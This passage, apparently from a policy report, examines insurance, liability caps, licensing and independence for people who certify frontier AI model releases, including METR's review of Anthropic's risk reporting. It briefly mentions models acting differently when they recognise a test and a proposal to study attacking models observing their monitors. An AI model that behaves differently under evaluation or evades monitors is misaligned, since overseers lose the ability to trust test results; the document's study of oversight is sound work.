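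Side A insurance, which covers directors and officers when their company cannot indemnify them, would matter most to a signer if a catastrophe bankrupted the developer. It also matters when shareholders sue on the company's behalf, because Delaware law lets the company pay a defendant's legal costs in such cases but not the damages or settlement. Insurers paid when Boeing's directors settled such a suit over the 737 MAX.

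Marsh might have no D&O cover. Many policies cover employees below officer rank only for claims by investors or claims that also name a director. A developer that appointed her as signer should have the insurer name her post in the policy. Even with that change, the policy would normally exclude claims for injury and property damage. If patients died while the hospitals' computers were down, their families' claims against her would usually fall under the company's general liability policy, which typically covers employees for what they do at work.

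Professional indemnity insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance, covers careless mistakes by people who sell expert services. It would suit an outside auditor who certifies a developer's compliance. An employee who signs for her own company is not selling a service to a client, so the usual policy would be a poor fit.

None of these policies is meant to pay for deliberate wrongdoing. D&O insurers commonly fund the defence until a final judgment establishes fraud or a deliberate crime, and may then refuse to pay the damages. California forbids insurers to cover wilful acts, but recklessness and gross negligence generally remain insurable, according to Blank Rome's *California’s Bar on Coverage for Willful Acts under Insurance Code Section 533*. Public.Law's *CA Ins Code Section 533.5* also bars insurers from paying a criminal fine or the cost of defending someone whom a local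 district attorney has charged. A signer accused of perjury in California would therefore have to rely on her employer or her savings for a lawyer, even if she was innocent.

Insurance cover can also run out. Executives often share a single limit, and lawyers' bills may count towards it. After the accounting scandal at the German payments company Wirecard, a former authorised signatory sued the D&O insurer over public relations costs. Rödl & Partner's *D&O insurance* (2025) cites the Frankfurt court's ruling and warns that legal and publicity costs can consume much of the sum insured before anyone pays damages. If Marsh's chief executive hired lawyers first, little cover might be left for Marsh.

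An employee also depends on the employer to keep paying the premiums, as Compliance Monitor's *Protect yourself* pointed out to staff in British finance. D&O policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, regardless of when the mistake happened. If Marsh left the company and it then cancelled the policy, she could face an uninsured claim two years later over a certificate she signed while she was covered.

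### Insurers and AI in late 2026

Insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The Information reported in April 2026 that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes exclusions filed for general liability, professional liability, and directors' and officers' (D&O) policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions this year.

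One exclusion, filed by W.R. Berkley, would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An accountancy firm with that exclusion would lose cover for part of its work, but the signer at a frontier developer would lose nearly all cover, because almost every claim against her would involve AI.

Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed. Large developers also negotiate their own terms and may keep AI within their D&O cover. But the market is moving towards less cover. Verisk, whose standard wording most American business insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January. In July it confirmed that it was drafting more for AI agents.

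Specialist insurers sell some of the missing cover, mostly to businesses that use AI. CSIS reports that Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion, five times that limit, and the company agreed to pay it from its own funds.

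Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies that a business owns to insure itself. Delaware allows a captive to insure managers and employees, but the policy must exclude deliberate crime and fraud established by a final judgment. A captive sets money aside for claims, but most of it comes from the developer.

### A fortune of $50 million and a loss of $10 billion

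With or without insurance, an individual can pay for very little of a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. A signer worth $50 million can't lose more than that, so their expected damages are at most 1% of $50 million, or $0.5 million, which is 0.5% of the expected harm. If the catastrophe happened and the victims took everything the signer owned, they would recover 50 cents for every $100 they lost.

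The signer's exposure also stops rising once the harm exceeds their fortune. For a signer worth less than $50 million, a 1% chance of a $50 million accident would cost as much, on average, as a 1% chance of a $10 billion catastrophe. A 2% chance of the accident would cost them twice as much, even though its expected harm is a hundred times smaller than the catastrophe's. A signer who thought only about damages would therefore put more effort into preventing the accident than the catastrophe.

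Supporters of personal liability might reply that damages don't have to match the harm to change behaviour. Because the signer doesn't pay for safeguards, a personal exposure of $0.5 million might be enough to make them insist on another month of testing. In the earlier model of the signer's decision, however, a launch bonus of the same size would cancel that incentive.

Some chief executives of AI companies are worth billions, and a signer with $5 billion could pay half of a $10 billion loss. But most of that wealth is likely to be shares in the developer, which would lose value after a catastrophe even without personal liability. Liability would therefore add less deterrence than the executive's wealth suggests.

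Damages therefore can't justify personal liability for catastrophes. The case for it has to rest on prison, disqualification, damage to the signer's reputation, or the better information a company produces when someone has to sign. Prison terms and disqualification are also capped, however great the harm, but a rich signer can't pay someone else to bear them.

### Keeping a signer willing and careful

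If insurance pays all the damages, the signer loses much of the financial reason to be careful. If the law forbids such insurance, anyone with a house and savings might refuse the job, leaving the company with candidates who own little or don't understand the risk.

Experience with company directors suggests that indemnities and insurance can remove almost all of the personal cost of liability. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found 13 cases in about 25 years in which non-executive directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs out of their own pockets. Insurers could in theory replace the lost incentive to take care by monitoring the people they cover, but *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (Baker and Griffith, 2010) found that directors' and officers' insurers did little monitoring.

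In Britain, a chapter of the FCA's rulebook, *GEN 6 Insurance against financial difficulties*, forbids a firm to pay a penalty that the regulator has imposed on one of the firm's employees or directors. Insurers can't pay the penalty either, but they can cover the cost of fighting the case. Under such a rule, someone who certified a model release could have insurance that paid for a good lawyer, but would have to pay any fine themselves.

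A certifier's fine has to be small enough for people to accept the job. JD Supra's *FCA fines Towergate & a former director* describes a case in which the FCA found Timothy Philip negligent in managing an insurance business that broke the rules on client money. The FCA fined him £60,000, after a discount for settling early, and barred him from responsibility for client or insurer money. Many executives could pay a fine of that size without losing their homes.

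A developer could get around a ban on reimbursement by giving the signer a large bonus after the fine, so the law would have to cover disguised payments. A higher salary paid from the start would weaken the deterrent less. The signer would receive it whether or not they were fined, so a fine for carelessness would still leave them worse off.

Germany requires a deductible, the part of a loss that the insured person must bear. Under a law quoted in Lexgo's *New regulation for D&O insurance*, a company's D&O policy must make a management board member pay at least 10% of the damage, up to at least one and a half times their fixed annual pay. Allianz's *D&O Liability Insurance* shows that the insurer sets its own board's deductible at these minimums.

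If the German rule applied to Marsh and her fixed pay were $600,000, she would have to contribute up to $900,000. Ten per cent of the hospitals' $40 million is $4 million, so she would pay the full $900,000, and she would pay no more for a $10 billion catastrophe. Commercial Risk's *Standalone D&O best option for German board members* reported that the deductible applies only when the company itself sues the board member, so it might not apply to a suit by hospitals. German board members can also buy insurance for the deductible with their own money, which replaces an uncertain loss with a predictable premium.

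Capping the damages a signer owes would be simpler. A statute could limit them to two years' pay and leave the developer liable for the rest. Victims of a $10 billion catastrophe would lose at most 0.5% of their compensation, even if the signer was worth $50 million, and many more people could accept the post. A cap would be harder to justify for a signer who had lied.

Disqualification threatens a certifier's future earnings, which insurance does not normally replace. It would matter less to someone about to retire, and in a small field each ban removes one of the few people who understand the work. But a regulator can impose it without waiting for a catastrophe.

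Suppose a ban would cost the signer $3 million in future pay, and a regulator checks one certificate in five. If a check always exposes skipped tests, skipping them has an expected cost of 20% of $3 million, or $600,000, which is more than the $0.5 million the signer could lose in damages in the earlier example. This cost also falls only on signers who skipped tests, so those who followed every required step have little to fear from a check. A modest uninsurable fine could work the same way, with the company paying for the signer's defence and the company or its insurer compensating any victims.

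### Compulsory insurance for the developer

Another approach is to make the developer buy insurance instead of relying on the signer's wealth. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for compulsory liability insurance modelled on nuclear power. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* prefers compulsory insurance to a system of licensed assessors, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, because developers would choose and pay the assessors. Like an assessor, an insurer wants the developer's business, but it loses its own money if it underestimates the risk.

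Suppose an insurer covered the full $10 billion. Ignoring overheads and profit, a fair premium for a 1% chance of paying out would be $100 million. A safeguard that halved the chance would save the developer $50 million in premiums, so it would be worth buying for $10 million. The same safeguard would reduce the expected damages of a signer with $50 million in wealth by only $250,000.

The insurer would have reason to look for such safeguards. Someone who works for an AI insurer argues in a LawAI post that once an insurer has sold a policy, it profits from every further reduction in risk. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how customers drive.

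But if the insurer covers only $300 million, the amount OpenAI reportedly arranged, its expected payout is $3 million. Halving the risk then saves it $1.5 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. The insurer has the same problem as the signer, on a larger scale, because it can't lose more than the policy limit. Compulsory insurance also does nothing about harm for which the developer isn't legally liable, so it would need to be combined with clear liability rules, such as those in the strict-liability bills.

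The most serious objection is that nobody knows how to price a rare catastrophe. An insurer that can't tell a 1% chance from one in 10,000 doesn't know whether to charge $100 million or $1 million for $10 billion of cover. Car insurers learn from millions of accidents, but there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. Insurers also rely on most of their customers not claiming at once, and one flaw in a popular model might harm thousands of insured businesses on the same day.

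Insurers can be slow to understand a risk even when losses are common, as happened with cyber insurance. According to another LawAI post, most organisations weren't required to report attacks and kept them quiet, so insurers struggled to learn how often attacks happened and what they cost. CSIS recounts that Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers had competed on price and done little to enforce good security.

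Insurers may also avoid learning too much about a client's weaknesses. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, recounts a lesson from its writer's time at a cyber insurance business, that a company which scans a client's network, finds a weakness and does nothing could be sued for that failure. Clients also hesitate to share internal data that the insurer might use to reject a claim. A frontier developer would have another reason for secrecy, since details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. The law could require developers to give insurers the same access as licensed assessors, but the insurers would still need people who could interpret the results.

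Raising more money to cover AI disasters is easier than estimating their probability more accurately. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) notes that the law caps liability at the insurance available, although the damage could exceed that amount. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but can cost them their capital if a specified disaster happens. These investors would have to estimate the same unknown probability as insurers.

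Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure the largest losses itself. Developers training models above a certain size would have to join, and each would pay a fee based on the risk its models posed. The government could then reward safer developers without going through an insurer, and would not have to find $10 billion of private capital for every policy. Trout concedes that even governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe. For smaller catastrophes, an official would have to set the fee with no more data than insurers have, and taxpayers would cover the loss if the official underestimated the risk.

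## Who could be qualified to certify

A law on release certificates would have to define who may judge whether a model's test results support releasing it. Insurance determines who pays after a disaster, but it doesn't provide the developer with someone able to make that judgment beforehand.

To be qualified, a signer needs the general technical knowledge to judge evidence about dangerous capabilities, familiarity with the particular model, and enough independence to refuse to certify it. They also need to answer to a professional body that can discipline them for careless certification, so that the consequences still apply if they change employers.

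### What medicines law requires

Under Article 49 of the EU's medicines directive, a Qualified Person normally needs a degree from a course of at least four years in a subject such as pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or biology. They also need at least two years' practical experience with a licensed manufacturer, including laboratory analysis of medicines. The EU's reform of medicines law moves the conditions into an annex, but the industry notice *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* says the new conditions "do not bring a real relief".

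Annex 16 calls for Qualified Persons to receive continuous training in the type of medicine they certify and how the factory makes it. The law requires little independence, and the Qualified Person is often an employee of the manufacturer. It relies instead on inspectors and the threat of discipline. In Britain, which kept the role after leaving the EU, professional bodies for pharmacists, chemists and biologists jointly assess candidates and can discipline them.

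AI has no equivalent of the degree, since someone can finish a doctorate in machine learning without learning anything about pathogens. Experience is also a poorer guide, because a method that worked on last year's model may fail on this year's, whereas two years of testing tablets stays useful for decades. As for discipline, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, can expel members who break its code of ethics, but people can build or test models without being members.

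### The knowledge behind one release

A judgment that a model's remaining risk is acceptable draws on at least six fields:

- biology and chemistry, to tell whether the model's instructions would work in a laboratory and which steps would still defeat a beginner
- cyberattack, to tell whether a flaw the model found in a test network would matter in a real one
- model behaviour, to tell whether the testers got the model's best effort and whether it acts differently when it recognises a test
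- information security, to tell whether a thief could copy the weights and run the model without its safeguards
- safeguards, to tell how the classifiers hold up against a skilled attacker who has weeks to try
- statistics, to tell which failure rates the tests rule out

Nobody is a specialist in all six. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of AI developers. They want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with additional expertise for subjects such as biological weapons. They expect few organisations to have all of this expertise soon, so a lead auditor would hire subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit.

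A Qualified Person relies on other people too. *Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?*, an industry article, describes the QP's central duty as withholding the certificate until that reliance is justified. A signature can therefore be meaningful even if the signer ran none of the tests.

Under the ethics code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, one engineer may sign the documents for an entire project, provided that the qualified engineer who prepared each technical segment has signed that segment. A release certificate could work the same way, with a biologist signing the biological findings and a statistician signing the error rates.

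The person who certifies the whole release would then be responsible mainly for how the parts fit together. Suppose the biologist concludes that the risk is low if the classifier blocks 95% of dangerous requests. The safeguards team reports that it blocks 96%, but tested only requests in English. Both specialists have signed true statements, but it would be unsafe to rely on the two together to release the model. To find that gap, the certifier must know enough about each field to ask what a figure covers, but doesn't need to be able to produce the figure.

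Ellen Marsh, the hypothetical head of safety who missed 600 unfinished tests, failed at this kind of question. A better virologist in her job would probably have missed them too, but an engineer who had watched models work on long tasks might have asked at once what the testers did when time ran out.

### Employee, assessor, panel or official

The people who know a model best usually work for its developer, so a law that requires a more independent signer tends to result in one who knows less about the model.

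| Signer | Access to evidence | Independence from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Everything, including doubts that colleagues mention over lunch | Weak, because salary, shares and friendships depend on the company |
| Outside assessor | What a contract or statute obliges the developer to provide | Moderate, and weaker if the developer chooses and pays the assessor |
| Expert panel | Usually a prepared file and a few days of questions | Strong if members hold no shares and don't want jobs there |
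| Public official | Whatever the statute allows | Strong, though ministers may apply pressure |

Paying an employee a fixed salary would not remove the conflict of interest if she also owns shares in the company. If her shares are worth $4 million and a successful launch would raise their value by 10%, she stands to gain $400,000 by certifying the release. The company could make her sell the shares, but staff at a private company often can't sell when they want to.

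An outside assessor can get deep access to a developer's internal data. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up its own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers couldn't check its reasoning.

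METR also had this access because Anthropic agreed to it, and a company that dislikes one review can decline the next. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would require the largest developers to give licensed assessors unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems on request.

A panel can cover more fields than one person can, and its members can correct one another. If each of five members independently reaches the right answer 80% of the time, a majority will be right about 94% of the time. But if all five read the same report, and the testers who wrote it counted time-outs as refusals, the members may all make the same mistake, and the panel is then no better than one reader. Liability also weakens when five people share it. A panel would do better if each member signed for a named subject and the chair signed for the whole.

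A government official has no shares in the company and can use legal powers, but governments pay much less than AI developers do. An official who visits twice a year will also learn little beyond what the company has prepared. American nuclear regulators address this with resident inspectors, who work at the plant every day and move on after a few years so that they don't grow too close to its staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest similarly embedding auditors in AI companies, where they would see at least as much as ordinary employees.

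Different kinds of certifiers could work together without a new government corps. Gomez and colleagues examine one internal audit arrangement in which a chief audit executive inside the company works with outside specialists. The executive can keep control of the most sensitive material, while the specialists provide skills and credibility. Gomez and colleagues also find that scarce AI expertise matters most when auditing the model itself. Ordinary security auditors can check much of the logging, access control and incident response around it, and existing methods for auditing governance suit questions such as who may override a safety decision.

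An employee is the natural choice to certify that the released model is the one that was tested. The opinion that its risk is acceptable should come from someone who gains nothing from the launch. A resident inspector or assessor with a statutory right of access could base that opinion on direct knowledge of the model, not just on documents.

### Attempts to license software engineers

Texas began to license software engineers in 1998, which forced the profession to decide whether it wanted licensing. The ACM's council opposed it in May 1999 because it considered licensing premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. In 2000 the ACM also left a joint project with the IEEE Computer Society to define the knowledge a software engineer needs, because it thought the project had become too closely tied to licensing.

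The ACM worried mainly that licences would give false assurance. If nobody knew which practices reliably produced safe software, a licence would show only that its holder had learned practices of unknown value. Supporters of licensing, including the software engineering pioneer David Parnas, replied that the public already depended on software for its safety and needed some way to tell who was competent to write it. Both arguments apply to frontier models, but the ACM's is stronger there because the methods for testing models are newer and change faster than those for testing programs in the 1990s.

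The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the licensing exams that American states use, first offered a professional engineering exam in software in April 2013. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings. The council announced in 2018 that it would drop the exam and held the last one in April 2019.

Demand for the software engineering exam could have been low even if the exam was good, because most states let manufacturers' employees do engineering work without a licence, so few software jobs required one. Candidates also usually needed years of experience, often under a licensed engineer, and hardly any software engineers had a licensed boss. A law that barred releases without a licensed signer would create demand immediately, but somebody would still have to write the exam.

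Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposed a much broader licence in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, an article that first circulated in 2024. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. The profession would develop technical standards for each area of use and police its own members. Sharma argues that engineers build harmful systems either because they don't know how to build better ones or because their employers tell them not to.

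The best argument for licensing engineers is that it would help them resist pressure to skip tests. An engineer whose manager wants to skip a test can answer that they would lose their licence, and any licensed replacement would have to give the same answer. The company would therefore have a harder time finding a more willing signer. Licensing also affects how engineers design a system, long before there is a release to certify.

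However, a profession can't discipline people for breaking standards it hasn't yet agreed on. It may also protect established members by going easy on colleagues or making entry needlessly hard. Sharma's licence would cover a huge workforce, including people who build shopping assistants, to reach the few whose decisions could contribute to a catastrophe.

Licensing only the people who sign frontier releases would avoid most of that burden, but a profession of perhaps a hundred people would struggle to discipline itself. Most members of a disciplinary panel would have worked with the accused, competed with them for a job or hoped to hire them. The panel would need a majority of outsiders, advised by specialists.

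### How often safety researchers agree

An examiner can license people for good judgment only if there is some way to recognise it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study Anthropic published in August, measured how often AI safety researchers agreed about which research was worth doing.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field read 135 research proposals written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. One proposal was to study whether an attacking model gains anything from observing the system that monitors it. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

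Working alone, researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Discussion didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

Baig and colleagues then made a test for AI models from the clearest cases. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time. A more usual measure of agreement gives 83%, but only 50 of the 92 pairs had the scores required to calculate it.

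The 77% therefore applies to easy cases, and it measures agreement rather than accuracy. Nobody carried out the research to see which project succeeded, so all ten researchers could prefer the same proposal and be wrong.

Certifying a release is also a different task from the researchers'. A signer would judge one model against a standard of acceptable risk, with weeks to read test results and question the testers. The researchers compared short plans for future work, sometimes outside their own specialties, and had no test results to settle disagreements. Senior specialists with such evidence might agree much more often, or less often if the evidence is ambiguous and they disagree about how much risk the public should bear.

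In about 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, a mistake a second reader can catch. But 23% came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise or how future models would behave, and 21% came from different views of what makes research valuable. An examiner can test for careless reading but can't easily determine which expectation about future models is right, so marking one wrong might only record a difference of opinion.

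An examiner could still test part of a signer's competence by giving candidates 20 old release files, each with a planted error such as a set of miscounted time-outs, and passing anyone who finds at least 16. A candidate who finds such errors half the time would have less than a 1% chance of passing, while one who finds them 90% of the time would have about a 96% chance. The examiner would also need to mix in some clean files to catch candidates who object to everything. Passing would show that someone can tell when evidence is flawed, but not that they can judge how dangerous a model is when the evidence is sound.

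### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause.

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed less certainty in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading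 indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public report had thus understated the acceleration.

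Anthropic can fairly defend its wording, since 1.97 is less than two and the private report gave reasons to think the true figure was lower. Its staff also knew more about the company's research than METR did, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the wording. The public version left out the uncertainty, and outsiders with enough access to compare the two versions noticed. The episode is better evidence that certifiers should be independent than that they should have to pass a harder exam.

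It also shows how a signer could certify a literally true sentence and still mislead readers. If the certificate had been required to give the central estimate, range and threshold together, readers would have seen how close the estimate was to the threshold.

Outside review had affected these reports before. METR (2026) assessed the same section of the February Risk Report and, in an updated review in May, expected Anthropic to revise the public text. After November's assessment, Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

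### Competence rules for auditors

The FRONTIER Act regulates the competence of audit firms much more than that of the auditors who sign. A firm that audits a developer's compliance must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The lead auditor who signs doesn't need that expertise, so an accountant could sign lawfully if the firm had used the right specialists.

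The bill is stricter with independent verification organisations, the licensed assessors of catastrophic risk. An applicant must describe the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Expert panels on particular risks would advise the government on granting and revoking licences. The bill requires no degree, exam or minimum experience for the lead partner who signs, though the Under Secretary for AI Security could add these by regulation.

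Brundage and colleagues go further and propose an accreditation programme for individuals. A basic tier would cover AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity or alignment. An oversight body modelled on the one that inspects company auditors in America could revoke credentials. The group also thinks lead auditors should sign their findings, citing evidence that this improved results in financial auditing. Several contributors work for model evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from greater demand for audits, though the plan would also expose those evaluators to inspection.

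Competence and independence are hard to combine because many of the best-qualified people own part of a frontier developer, and excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would forbid a lead auditor to own shares directly in the company under audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclosed them. They would also let a recent employee join as a specialist with a narrow task. The FRONTIER Act bars financial interests between the developer and the audit firm, and requires the compliance audit report to disclose individual staff members' conflicts of interest.

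### How many people could sign

No register of eligible people exists, so any figure is an estimate. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. Suppose growth and people from neighbouring fields such as security bring the relevant number to 1,000. If 20% have enough experience to lead the assessment of a frontier model, and 30% of those neither work for a frontier developer nor own shares in one, about 60 people could sign independently.

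Both percentages are guesses. The estimate falls to 15 with 600 people and shares of 10% and 25%, and rises to 225 with 1,500 people and shares of 30% and 50%. The independence condition lowers the estimate substantially. Without it, the middle estimate would be 200.

Demand would also be small at first. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, describing its targets as a "handful of companies". If eight companies each needed an independent signer and a deputy, they would need 16 people, which is about a quarter of the middle estimate and more than the lowest. Some candidates would refuse the liability, and those who accepted would leave jobs at the evaluators and government institutes that already check these companies.

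The bill's sponsors seem to have foreseen a shortage of licensed assessors. Once the government had licensed one with room for a client, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether there were enough. Brundage and colleagues would look for recruits in universities, where many researchers have the technical skills and could use the extra income. Training them as specialists might take months, but a lead signer also needs to have worked on several releases from the inside, and they could get that experience almost only at the companies they would later have to judge.
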